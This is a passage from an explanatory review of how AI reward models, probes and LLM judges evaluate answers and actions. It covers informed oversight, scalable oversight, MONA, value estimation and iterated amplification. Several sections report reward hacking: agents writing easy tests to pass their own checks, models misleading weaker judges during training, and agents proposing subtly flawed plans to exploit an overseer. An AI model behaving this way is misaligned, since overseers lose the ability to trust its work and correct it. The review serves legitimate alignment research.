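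Accuracy far below chance means that training lowered the scores of paraphrased agreement relative to paraphrased disagreement. The probabilities of all possible next words must add up to 1, so making one expression of agreement more likely makes others that fit the same place less likely. The explicit model doesn't have this problem because its score comes from a hidden state, which can be similar for sentences with the same meaning.

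The next table shows how often the two kinds of model ranked answers correctly in more realistic tests, averaged over six language models.

| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New chat answers | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated chat answers | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | New maths answers | 97.1% | 97.2% |
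| Maths | Maths answers from another dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit model does worse when the subject stays the same but the wording changes, especially on maths from another dataset. It does better when it is trained on chat and then judges maths and code. Reliance on wording doesn't explain this advantage, and Razin and colleagues leave the explanation to later work.

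### What hidden states add

The explicit model's success suggests that hidden states may be a better source of judgements than output probabilities. But its training also changed the hidden states, so the information may not have been there before. Probes avoid this problem because they leave the language model unchanged. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) reports that probes could predict whether reasoning models' intermediate answers were correct. The models often kept rechecking after reaching a correct answer, which suggests that they made poor use of this information.

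A probe's success is hard to interpret without a comparison. For example, *What Am I Missing?* (2026) used hidden states to predict how often a model's attempts would succeed, and reported Brier scores of 0.157 for a small model and 0.121 for a larger one. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. If 85% of attempts succeeded, always predicting 0.85 would score 0.128 without using hidden states.

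In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half of them did, and the other half contained one change that made them invalid. The model answered "yes" every time, so its accuracy was 50%. A probe of the model's internal activations gave a valid conclusion a higher score than an invalid one about 96% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing (a measure called AUROC).

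Most of this information was already in the model's output. The model computes one score for "yes" and another for "no". The "yes" score was always higher, so the model always answered "yes", but the difference was larger for a valid conclusion than for an invalid one 89% of the time. Requiring a larger difference before counting the answer as "yes" raised accuracy to 81%, and showing the model four worked examples had almost the same effect. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the score difference ranked almost as many pairs correctly (98.0%) as the probe did (98.9%).

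Balanced accuracy gives a low score to a judge that approves everything, but it can also give a low score to a judge that ranks answers well but has a badly placed threshold. Before post-training, the smallest model already ranked conclusions well but answered "yes" to nearly all of them, so post-training didn't cause this threshold problem.

Part of the probe's success came from how plausible the conclusions sounded, since a probe still ranked 82% of pairs correctly without the premises. To remove such clues, Villuri and colleagues described an ant's moves on a grid and asked the model whether a given final position was right. After two or three moves, the score difference ranked 59% of pairs correctly and the probe 70%. After four to six moves, both were close to chance. The hidden states seem to contain a judgment of a proposed answer only when the model can work out at least part of the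 correct one.

When the models wrote their own conclusions, simple features of the text, such as length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did. These models often failed by writing fragments, so a reader could see the failure from the text alone.

Other recent studies also find that hidden states usually add little to predictions of correctness. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) added them to a predictor that already used the models' outputs. AUROC rose by 3 and 6 percentage points for two models on multiple-choice questions, and by less than half a point on a second task, where the output-based predictor was already close to perfect. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared probes of hidden states with predictions based on the prompt, including how hard that type of question was. Hidden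 states improved the accuracy of predicting correctness by at most about 3 points. The paper notes that a model's hidden states must reflect whether it will refuse a question, because the model determines that, but they need not reflect whether its answer is correct, because that also depends on the world.

Hidden states added more to predictions of correctness when a model had not yet stated its answer. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) examined the first 48 tokens of such attempts. A probe of the hidden states predicted whether the eventual answer would be correct with an AUROC of 76%, compared with 52% for surface features and 64% for a classifier based on the words used. However, a fine-tuned language model predicted better from the text than that classifier, and hidden states did not predict correctness better than every text-only method.

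A probe also has to learn from answers already marked by someone, and it may not work on other kinds of question. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Orgad and colleagues in which probes worked on tasks similar to those they had trained on, such as other factual questions, but failed on different kinds of task. Orgad and colleagues concluded that language models represent truthfulness in several separate ways rather than in one general way.

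## Whether a capable agent can judge another agent's actions

Language models gain little from checking their own answers, partly because a model tends to miss the same mistakes twice. A separate judge may avoid this problem and can also be more capable than the agent it judges. A chess master, for example, can usually tell a beginner how good their moves were. In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, worked out when such a judge gives an agent the right incentives. His condition is about what the judge knows, and a more capable judge may still fail to meet it.

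### Judging an action with the agent's own knowledge

An overseer is a person or system that judges an agent's actions and sets its rewards. In *Abstract approval-direction*, an essay on Arbital, Christiano describes agents that choose whichever action their overseer would rate highest after reflection. He argues that rating an action is much easier than rating a possible future, since judging a future that spans billions of years might take more wisdom than anyone has. To judge an action well enough to guide the agent, the overseer needs to know everything the agent knows "and nothing more".

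In his example, an agent chooses between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The overseer only has to work out which box is more likely to contain the diamond, not know where it is, using at least as much evidence and thinking time as the agent has. An agent that tries to predict the overseer's verdict will then pick the same box as an agent that tries to find the diamond.

A Bayesian model makes the argument precise. Let U(a) be the true value of action a. The agent and the overseer start with the same prior probabilities and update them correctly, and the overseer has all of the agent's evidence and possibly more. The overseer uses its own estimate as the reward:

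reward(a) = E[ U(a) | what the overseer knows ]

The agent doesn't know everything the overseer knows, so it can only maximise the reward it expects:

E[ reward(a) | what the agent knows ] = E[ U(a) | what the agent knows ]

The two sides are equal because a less informed estimate is the average of the better informed estimates that might replace it. If the agent expected the overseer to rate an action higher than the agent does, it would already have a reason to raise its own estimate. The agent therefore gets the most reward, on average, by taking the action it believes is best.

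Suppose the agent in the running example believes that A succeeds 70% of the time and B 60%. The overseer knows whether a database is online, but the agent doesn't and considers both possibilities equally likely. If the database is online, A succeeds 90% of the time and B 40%. If it is offline, A succeeds 50% of the time and B 80%. The agent expects a reward of 0.70 for A and 0.60 for B, so it takes A. When the database is offline, the overseer gives A only 0.50 and would have given B 0.80. Averaged over many cases, though, A still earns a higher reward than B, so it is the right choice for an agent that can't check the database.

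Now suppose that only the agent knows whether the database is online. The overseer always gives A a reward of 0.70 and B a reward of 0.60. The agent maximises its reward by always taking A, even when it knows that the database is offline and that B's chance of success is 30 percentage points higher. The overseer may know far more than the agent about everything else, but without this one fact it gives the worse action the higher reward whenever the database is offline.

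If the overseer and the agent have different priors, a similar problem arises, because the agent gets more reward by catering to opinions it considers mistaken. In general, according to Arbital's *Informed oversight*, the overseer's reward must be an estimate of the action's value that is efficient relative to the agent, meaning that the agent can't predict the overseer's errors.

### Why a cleverer judge may know less about the action

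The Bayesian model assumes that anyone who has the evidence also knows everything that follows from it, but real reasoners know only the consequences they have worked out. For example, when two chess players look at the same board, the stronger one may see more overall but not have analysed the line that led the weaker one to sacrifice a piece.

An agent that searches for good actions will usually know something about its chosen action that a more capable overseer doesn't. It compares many candidates and usually settles on one because it has found an argument in its favour. The overseer sees the action but not the argument, and may have spent its time thinking about other candidates.

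Arbital illustrates this with a Sudoku puzzle that has many solutions. The agent solves the puzzle but hands over only part of its solution, and the overseer wants to reward parts that can be extended to a full solution. The overseer can solve the puzzle too, but most of its solutions won't match the agent's part, so to judge that part it has to search again for one that does.

Here the agent can provide its full solution, which is easy to check. This works whenever a good action has a short proof of its quality, since the agent benefits from providing one. But some actions are good only because they lack a flaw. For example, one exploitable line is enough to show that a program is insecure, but there may be no comparably short proof that a program is secure. The agent has an incentive to reveal the arguments for its action but not the arguments against it.

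Another remedy is to show the overseer the agent's thinking as well as its action. This gives the overseer the information it lacked if it can interpret that thinking, which is hard when the agent is a neural network. Christiano hoped to strengthen the overseer by letting it consult copies of the agent, a method called amplification. That plan still requires solving informed oversight, the problem of getting the overseer to know whatever the agent knows about its action.

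### Actions that work for reasons nobody has found

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, asked Christiano why an overseer couldn't just give a low rating to any action it doesn't understand. Christiano answered that this would rule out too many good actions. Some actions work reliably even though it is hard to find out why, and he thought intelligent human behaviour may depend heavily on such regularities. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone explained how it reduces pain. An overseer that required explanations would stop its agent from using this kind of knowledge, so less cautious developers would have more capable agents.

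Dai then suggested giving the overseer the agent's training data so that it could see that the action works. Christiano replied that having the data doesn't guarantee finding the same patterns in it. Training adjusts the agent's parameters over a huge number of examples, and an overseer that reads the same examples may learn less from them. If the overseer accepts the action just because the results were good, the agent may again know something the overseer doesn't, such as why those results only looked good.

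Dai also proposed that the overseer ask itself how much it would approve of the action if the idea had been its own. The overseer would sometimes approve an action with harmful side effects, but it would make the same mistake when acting alone. Christiano disagreed, because someone who devises a sophisticated plan normally understands why it works. The exceptions are lucky guesses and plans found by a very powerful search, which he considered dangerous for the same reason.

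The risk depends on whether the overseer thought of the plan or the agent proposed it. Suppose 2% of the plans that look good to the overseer have a hidden flaw. If the overseer thinks of a good-looking plan itself, the plan has a 2% chance of being flawed. But if the agent can recognise the flaw, and the flaw makes a plan look slightly better, the agent earns the most reward by proposing flawed plans every time. Each of these plans would look just as good if the overseer had thought of it, so asking Dai's question doesn't reveal the higher risk.

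But people also act on what has worked before, without understanding why it worked. Christiano acknowledged that an overseer who reasons this way runs the same risk, and that an overseer who refuses to reason this way loses useful knowledge. Dai gave the example of someone who tries several ways to protect a computer network and keeps the one after which the attack detector reports nothing. If that method only kept the detector from registering attacks, the person has made the same mistake, even though no agent deceived them.

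### How well language models judge other models

In experiments, language models that solved more problems were generally better at judging answers, but barely better when the problems were hard. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models answer about 4,400 problems in maths, general knowledge and reasoning. Each model then judged answers from all of them without seeing the correct answers. On problems of medium difficulty, the correlation between solving ability and balanced accuracy was above 0.9. On hard maths problems, balanced accuracy levelled off at about 65% as solving ability increased.

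The judges often worked out their own answer and compared it with the one they were judging. This led them to reject correct answers when their own were wrong. On hard problems, the judges' own solutions contained mistakes in 39.1% of the cases where they rejected a correct answer.

The strength of the model being judged mattered most for catching wrong answers. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths answers from the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Suppose 70% of a model's answers are correct and the judge approves 95% of those. If the judge rejects 68% of the wrong answers, 87% of the answers it approves are correct, but if it rejects only 17%, that falls to 73%, barely above the 70% without a judge.

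Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the kinds of mistakes the models make. Weak models often contradict themselves, which a judge can notice without solving the problem. Strong models tend to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. The judge and the stronger model in the example above are both Qwen models, so shared blind spots may explain part of the drop. But nearly all the judges showed the same pattern. Using a better judge didn't help much with strong models either. Filtering their maths answers through GPT-4o raised the share of correct ones by at most about 10 percentage points, roughly as much as filtering through a 7-billion-parameter model.

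The pattern also appears when judges review an agent's actions instead of its answers. In *FormalJudge* (2026), four Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters looked for deception in records of actions by agents of the same four sizes. Accuracy fell as the agents got larger, and the smaller judges did worse. Letting the judges reason in writing first didn't consistently help. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) estimates that oversight of a system 400 Elo points stronger than the overseer would succeed 51.7% of the time in a debate game and less than 14% of the time in three other games.

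A judge's accuracy depends on its relationship to the model it judges as well as on its own capability. In the study of 37 models described earlier, Lu and colleagues found that better solvers were more accurate judges overall, but their leniency towards their own wrong answers extended to other models in their family. They were slightly less likely to approve wrong answers from other families. Verification helped less the more similar the two models' solutions were. Using a judge from another developer may therefore help, but *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

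A judge that can reason well can still err because it lacks a fact. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) describes a test of judges on 4,530 answers to questions about perovskite solar cell research. Only 20.4% of the answers were correct. Without reference answers, Claude Opus rejected 30.7% of the correct ones because it had no way to check statistics about that body of research. Its agreement with the truth, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Qwen3-14B scored 0.09. It approved 46% of the wrong answers and, as the other figures imply, about 59% of the correct ones.

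### When the judge's approval becomes the reward

A judge can be fairly accurate on a fixed set of answers but become unreliable once an agent trains on its approval, because training reinforces whatever answers the judge approves, including wrong ones. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a Gemini model on competition-style maths problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, 2026). The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

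During training, the reward kept rising, but the judge's verdicts matched the truth less and less, and the share of correct answers fell after an early peak. This happened sooner when the researchers weakened the judge further. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained much smaller models and found that how far they eventually misled a judge depended more on how well the judge told right answers from wrong ones at the start than on the capability gap. However, 12 pairings of model and judge were too few to separate the two explanations.

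Kenton and colleagues also trained a critic, which earned reward by convincing the judge that an answer was wrong. The critic can supply arguments against an answer, which the answering model has no incentive to reveal. With the critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and peak accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% from training on the correct answers. The critic needed a strict word limit because in early trials it won almost every time by writing at length.

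### Rewarding a forecast instead of the outcome

When an agent learns from later outcomes, it can discover plans that earn a high reward for reasons its overseer doesn't see. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose replacing those outcomes with the overseer's forecast. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. For each action, the agent maximises only

immediate reward + overseer's forecast of how much the action will help later

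Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise the whole return. Under MONA, the agent still learns to take actions with later benefits, but only if the overseer can predict those benefits.

In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues trained a Gemini 1.5 Flash model to solve Python programming problems in two steps. The model first wrote ten tests for the program, and another language model scored them for correctness but not for how thoroughly they covered the problem. The model then wrote the program, which was scored on how many of those tests it passed. The researchers ran the training ten times with ordinary training and ten times with MONA, using the same scores. The methods differed only in that ordinary training also gave the tests credit for the program's later score.

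The agents with ordinary training learned to write correct but very easy tests. Their programs scored well on those tests and badly on a separate set of thorough ones. The MONA agents scored lower on their own tests but higher on the thorough ones. Training on the overseer's imperfect forecast therefore produced better programmers than training on the measured outcome.

In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan asked Lindner, who worked on the study, why the MONA agents didn't also write easy tests, which are just as correct as hard ones. Lindner answered that MONA gives the agent no reason to prefer easy tests, and that the scoring model probably gave thorough tests higher scores even though its instructions mentioned only correctness. The researchers didn't test a version that rewarded correctness alone, so the experiment's success may have depended on an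 overseer that could roughly recognise good tests.

When Farquhar and colleagues based the forecast on rollouts in a different task, with a fixed model playing out the later step, the agent learned to exploit that model's behaviour and the unwanted strategies returned. They conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on its observed consequences.

MONA doesn't solve informed oversight, because an agent can still earn a high reward with a single action that looks better than it is. It also prevents the agent from learning good actions that the overseer wouldn't have predicted to be good. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players, who understood its strength only after the game. Farquhar and colleagues think an agent trained with MONA would have had little or no chance of learning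 that move. They thought it unnecessary to accept this limitation for the systems of early 2025 and intended the method for later ones, whose plans and results people might no longer be able to evaluate.

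## Breaking an action's value into predictions about what follows

Under MONA, an overseer has to predict in a single judgement how much an action will help later. Most reinforcement learning algorithms split that judgement into smaller predictions of the action's reward, the next state, and how good that state is. These predictions improve with experience, so an agent that can't judge an action's value directly may still be able to work it out from them.

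### One step at a time

The Bellman equation combines the parts. Suppose, as before, that A leads to a good position 60% of the time and a poor one 40% of the time, and that the agent succeeds 90% of the time from the good position and 40% from the poor one. B always leads to a middling position, from which the agent succeeds 60% of the time. The agent starts with every estimate at 0.50 and uses the equation to update each one once per round.

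| Estimate | At the start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good position | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Poor position | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Middling position | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Action A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Action B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The task ends one step after each position, so the first round corrects the positions' values. The estimates for A and B don't change yet, because the agent computes them from the old values of 0.50. In the second round, it uses the corrected values, and both estimates are correct.

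This calculation assumes that the agent knows all the probabilities. An agent that learns only from its own experience moves each estimate part of the way towards what it observes. If it moves 10% of the way each time, one success from the good position raises that position's estimate from 0.50 to 0.55. The next time A leads there, A's estimate rises from 0.50 to 0.505. Over many attempts, if the steps gradually shrink, the estimates approach the values in the last column.

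Splitting the question this way can help the agent estimate the value of actions it rejects. If C usually leads to a position that the agent also reaches by taking A, each attempt through A improves the estimate for C. The bandit learner couldn't do this because its actions led to no further states. The agent still has to try C to find out where it leads, but a few trials may be enough if the result is nearly always the same. A driver who takes a wrong turn once and comes out at a familiar junction knows roughly how much time the mistake added.

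### Estimates that agree with each other and are wrong

The Bellman error is the difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation. If it is zero for every action in every state, all the values are correct. Fujimoto and colleagues give two reasons why a small Bellman error is still poor evidence that the values are accurate.

One reason is the cancellation described in the first section, where estimates nearly satisfy the equation if they are all too high by a similar amount. An action's value error is the discounted sum of the Bellman errors from that action onward under the policy, so small errors with the same sign can add up to a large one. With a discount factor of 0.99 and an average absolute Bellman error of 1, the average value error can be anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

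The other reason is missing data. Suppose every reward is 0, so every true value is 0, and the data contain only one step, from a first state to a second. With γ = 0.9, an agent can value the first state's action at 90 and the second's at 100, and the equation holds exactly for this step, since 90 = 0 + 0.9 × 100. Because the data contain no step from the second state, any other number would fit as well as 100, as long as the first estimate is 90% of it.

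Fujimoto and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice by estimating the values of expert policies for simulated robots. The data came either from the expert or from a noisier version of it, and the noisier data covered fewer of the situations the expert would meet. One method adjusted both sides of the equation to reduce the Bellman error directly. The other, fitted Q-evaluation, held the next state's estimate fixed while moving the current one towards it, then updated the fixed estimate and repeated. The table shows the results for a humanoid robot, with value errors as a percentage of the average true value.

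| Noise in the data | Direct method: squared Bellman error | Direct method: value error | Fitted Q-evaluation: squared Bellman error | Fitted Q-evaluation: value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 6% | 45.58 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 69% | 137.83 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 63% | 483.69 | 10% |

At the highest noise level, the direct method's estimates were almost perfectly consistent with each other but six times less accurate than estimates that badly violated the Bellman equation. The direct method could reduce the Bellman error by changing its estimates for actions missing from the data. Fitted Q-evaluation couldn't do this, so it depended on the network generalising sensibly to those actions. Consistency therefore doesn't show that estimates are right, and checking them eventually requires comparing them with what actually happened.

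### Estimates that are never too high

Bellman errors can cancel or mislead when they have different signs or when some are unknown. If one could guarantee, for every state and action, that the estimate is no higher than the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, the sum of the errors could not be positive, so every estimate would be at or below the true value.

Eshwar, Thoppe and colleagues (2025), in *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case*, built a training method on this one-sided condition. In each round, the method considers only critics that satisfy the condition for the current policy and don't lower any earlier estimate. It picks the one farthest from the previous critic, which raises the estimates as far as the constraints allow. The new policy then takes the action with the highest estimate. Eshwar and colleagues prove that the estimates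 never fall and never exceed the true values of the current policy, even if the network can't represent those values exactly.

Lower bounds on value guarantee a minimum return, but they can rank actions wrongly. Suppose the critic puts A's success rate at 0.50 or higher and B's at 0.55 or higher. The agent chooses B and is guaranteed a success rate of at least 0.55, even though the true rates are 0.70 for A and 0.60 for B. The policy's true value may also fall from one round to the next, as long as it stays above the estimates.

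In a simulated inventory problem, two older methods estimated the true returns very closely, while the new method's estimates were too low. Yet the new method found better policies on average. Here too, less accurate values led to better choices, though this time the errors all had a known direction.

The proof assumes that the algorithm has an exact model of the environment and starts from estimates that already satisfy the condition. For agents that learn from experience, the researchers replaced the strict condition with a penalty. On five simulated robot tasks, the resulting critics' estimates mostly stayed below the returns the agents received, and the policies did as well as or better than those of the standard method. *Reliable Policy Iteration* (Eshwar, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same approach also kept estimates below the returns on a pole-balancing task. On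 that task, two versions of Q-learning often predicted returns above 99.34, the most that any policy could earn, even while they were performing badly.

The method also stops learning when the network can't represent any higher estimates that satisfy the condition, even if the policy is still poor.

### Playing an action out

A rollout doesn't need estimates of later states, because the policy keeps choosing actions until the end. Each step requires only the policy's next action, which a good chooser can supply. An agent can therefore evaluate an action through a series of choices, even if it has no other way to evaluate it.

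The cost comes from chance. Each rollout in the running example ends in success or failure, so with n rollouts for each action, the standard error of the difference between A and B is

√((0.70 × 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.40) / n) = √(0.45 / n)

The evaluator needs about 180 rollouts of each action before the true difference of 0.10 equals two standard errors. Even then, the measured difference would exceed two standard errors only about half the time, because it is as likely to come out below 0.10 as above it. To have an 80% chance of exceeding two standard errors, the evaluator needs about 350 rollouts of each action. If each rollout takes another 40 steps, comparing two actions in one state requires 28,000 further choices. Detecting a difference of 0.01 takes about a hundred times as many.

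Rollouts require a way to score the final outcome, as well as a simulator or another way to return to the same state. A program can check the final answer to a maths problem or count the points in a game of Go. But if the task is to write a persuasive essay, someone still has to judge the essay that each rollout produces. Rollouts replace judging an action with judging the outcomes that follow it, which helps only if the outcomes are easier to judge.

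### Splitting a long path in half

One-step estimates and rollouts both become less reliable as tasks get longer, but for different reasons. In *Transitive RL*, Park, Oberai and colleagues (2025) explain that each one-step update inherits the errors of the estimate it learns from, so errors build up over a long task. Rollouts don't inherit these errors, but their results vary more on longer tasks.

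Park and colleagues try a third way of dividing the question, for tasks in which an agent has to reach a goal in as few steps as possible. The value of reaching goal g from state s is γ to the power of the number of steps. For any state w on the best route, the value of the whole trip is the product of the values of its two halves:

V(s, g) = V(s, w) × V(w, g)

The product is lower if w is not on the best route, so the agent can look for the w that makes it highest. Joining segments doubles their length each round, so a path of 1,000 steps takes about ten rounds (2^10 is 1,024), whereas one-step updates need about 1,000. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) makes the order explicit by repeatedly splitting each path at its midpoint until only single steps remain, then training the values of the shortest segments first.

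The method of Park and colleagues assumes that actions have certain effects. Chowdhury, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *GTRL*, show what goes wrong otherwise. In their example, an action leads with equal probability to a place one step from the goal or to one ten steps away. With γ = 0.99, the true value is

½ × 0.99² + ½ × 0.99¹¹ = 0.938

But the recorded data include trips in which the agent landed next to the goal by luck. The method treats that landing as a step the agent can choose, so it values the action at 0.99², or 0.980. More data won't correct this, because they will still include lucky trips.

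When outcomes are random, the rule for joining the halves still holds, but the value assigned to a single step is wrong. The ordinary Bellman equation gets this value right because it averages over the possible outcomes. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore add a one-step Bellman target and still join segments to cover long distances. Across 19 simulated tasks, their method had the highest average success rate of those they compared. How an evaluation is divided therefore matters less than whether the single-step values are correct.

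### Tree search and self-play

Tree search combines one-step prediction with learned evaluation. AlphaGo Zero, the successor to AlphaGo that learned without human games, searches with a single network that outputs move probabilities and a value. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how it works. For each move it has considered, the search keeps a count of visits and an average value. It then repeats the following steps 1,600 times:

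1. Starting from the current position, follow the moves with the highest sum of average value and a bonus. The bonus is larger for moves that the network considers likely and smaller for moves that the search has already visited often.
2. On reaching a position that is new to the search, run the network on it once to get its value and the probabilities of the next moves.
3. Add that value to the average of every move on the path that led there.

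Suppose a move has an average value of 0.52 after nine visits, and the tenth leads to a position that the network values at 0.32. The average falls to 0.50. The move's value is an average of the network's estimates for later positions, where the consequences of the move are easier to see. Silver and Hassabis (2017) explain in *AlphaGo Zero* that the program, unlike earlier Go programs, doesn't play rollouts to the end of the game during the search.

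The search rarely visits moves that look bad, so it learns little about how bad they are. This is the bandit problem again, and the bonus serves much the same purpose as the margin for uncertainty in the UCB method. To evaluate a beginner's move that the search would ignore, one has to play the move and then search the resulting position.

In training, the program plays both sides of a game and searches before every move. The network then learns, much as Leela's does, to match the search's visits and predict the winner. The next games use the updated network. Better move probabilities direct the search to better moves, so the results show more accurately who wins from a position when both sides play well. Training on these results improves the network's values, which also help the search find better moves. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), Christiano describes the network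 as having a moving target, because it learns to predict the search's output, and the search improves along with the network.

The program began with random moves. After three days and 4.9 million games, it beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. A larger network, trained for 40 days, had these ratings:

| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, most probable move, no search | 3,055 |
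| AlphaGo version that beat the European champion, with search | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo version that beat Lee Sedol, with search | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |

Without search, the network was nearly as strong as the full program that had beaten a professional two years earlier. Search added 2,130 Elo points. By the Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the same network with search. The moves it chooses without search are therefore far from the best it can find by evaluating later positions.

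Silver and colleagues compared separate policy and value networks with a combined network, training both on the same games. The combined network predicted moves slightly less accurately but values more accurately, and it played about 600 Elo points better. They attributed part of the gain to faster computation, and more of it to the two tasks pushing the network towards features useful for both. This supports the by-product reading a little, since learning to choose moves seems to have helped the network judge positions, but only in a network that was also trained on game results.

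### When the loop goes wrong

Alternating between evaluating a policy and revising its choices doesn't always improve the evaluations or the choices. *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* (Young and Sutton, 2020) presents a small task in which this process leads to the worst policy. An agent goes left or right, then passes through two states on the chosen side. The left path is worth 0 in total, and the true values of its first and second states are 0 and −1. The right path is worth 2 in total, and the true values of its states are 2 and 3.

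The critic has only two numbers for the four states. The first state on the left shares one with the second on the right, and the first on the right shares the other with the second on the left. Each round, the critic learns the exact values of the states that the current policy visits.

| Current policy | Estimate for going left | Estimate for going right | Next policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | −1 | Left |
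| Right | 3 | 2 | Left |

An agent that goes left never visits the right path, so the critic's −1 for going right comes from the second state on the left. An agent that goes right correctly values that path at 2, but the 3 from the second state on the right makes going left look even better. Either way, the agent ends up going left forever. Its critic has no error on any state it visits, so further training on those states can't help. With the rewards in a different order, the agent switches between left and right forever.

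AlphaGo Zero trains on its own judgements, but it has some protection against drifting into error. Its search tries alternatives to the preferred move, and the rules of Go determine exactly where they lead. As a commenter on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* pointed out, someone also eventually wins the game, which keeps the network's predictions tied to reality. The rules identify the winner correctly even when both players are terrible. On tasks without a clear winner, a loop that trains on its own judgements lacks this check and could drift.

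### What will happen and how much it matters

An action value mixes a prediction about what will happen with a decision about how much each outcome matters. Successor features keep the two apart. Suppose the reward at every step is a weighted sum of measurable features, such as whether the task succeeded and how many minutes passed. An action's successor features are the expected totals of these features, discounted if the reward is, when the agent takes the action and then follows its policy. The action value is

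Q(s, a) = sum over features of (weight × expected total of the feature)

The agent can learn the expected totals in the same way as ordinary values, since each total equals the feature's amount now plus its discounted total from the next state on. If the features record which state the agent is in, the totals form the successor representation. Chowdhury and colleagues mention an earlier method that uses this representation to correct for lucky outcomes in recorded data.

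In the running example, suppose A takes 20 minutes on average, B takes 5 and C takes 1.

| Action | Chance of success | Expected minutes | Value if time is free | Value if a minute costs 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 20 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.60 | 5 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

When taking longer starts to count against an action, B becomes the best action, and the agent can work this out without new experience. An agent that had stored only the values in the fourth column would have to relearn them.

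But the new values assume that the agent keeps following its old policy. If it would now hurry after taking A, A may be worth more than 0.50. One remedy is to store the expected totals for several policies, such as a careful one and a fast one, and give each action the highest value it has under any of them. With exact totals, an agent that always takes the highest-valued action does at least as well as any of the stored policies. The features must also include whatever the new reward depends on. If the agent never learned to predict damage to equipment, no choice of weights will show which action causes the least.

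Letcher and colleagues tested this kind of reuse with a simulated arm, but to go from goals about position to one about joint speed, they had to extract a transition model and train new policies inside it. With successor features that included the right measure of joint speed, an evaluator could have valued actions for the new goal immediately, though only under the agents' existing policies.

Reward decomposition is a simpler variant that keeps a separate action value for each part of the reward and adds them up. If each minute subtracts 0.01 from the reward, A has 0.70 for success and −0.20 for time, for a total of 0.50, while B has 0.60 and −0.05, for a total of 0.55. B is better because it saves 0.15 on time and loses only 0.10 on success, which the totals alone would not show.

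All the parts have to be based on the same later behaviour. Suppose the agent can finish A carefully, with the figures above, or quickly, with a 50% chance of success in 2 minutes. The careful finish is worth 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50 and the quick one 0.50 − 0.02 = 0.48. If the success part is based on the careful finish and the time part on the quick one, each part is correct for its own finish, but the total is 0.70 − 0.02 = 0.68, which the agent can't achieve either way.

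## Breaking a judgement into sub-questions answered in language

Splitting an action's value into rewards and next states works when an agent can observe both. It doesn't help much with a question such as whether a city should build a tram line, because nobody can list the states between the decision and its outcome, or visit them thousands of times. But a person can split the question into smaller ones in ordinary language, such as what the line would cost and who would use it. A model that can't judge the whole plan may be able to answer those questions, and training it on the combined answers might eventually teach it to judge plans directly.

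### Iterated amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, propose a training method based on this idea, called iterated amplification. It needs neither a reward nor correct answers to the main questions. Instead, an expert works with several copies of the model in training:

1. The expert receives a question and asks a sub-question that would help to answer it.
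2. A copy of the model answers. The expert reads the answer and asks another sub-question, up to a fixed number.
3. The expert combines the answers into an answer to the original question.
4. The model trains to give this combined answer by itself.
5. The expert repeats the process with copies of the improved model.

At first the model answers at random, so it can learn only from questions that the expert can answer unaided. Once it has learned to answer those, the expert can use its answers to work out slightly harder questions, which the model learns next. To save the expert's time, a second model learns to imitate how the expert splits questions and combines answers, and produces the first model's training data.

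AlphaGo Zero's training loop is similar, with tree search in place of the expert and the copies. But the rules of Go determine who won, whereas in iterated amplification, what counts as a good answer depends on how the expert splits questions and combines the answers.

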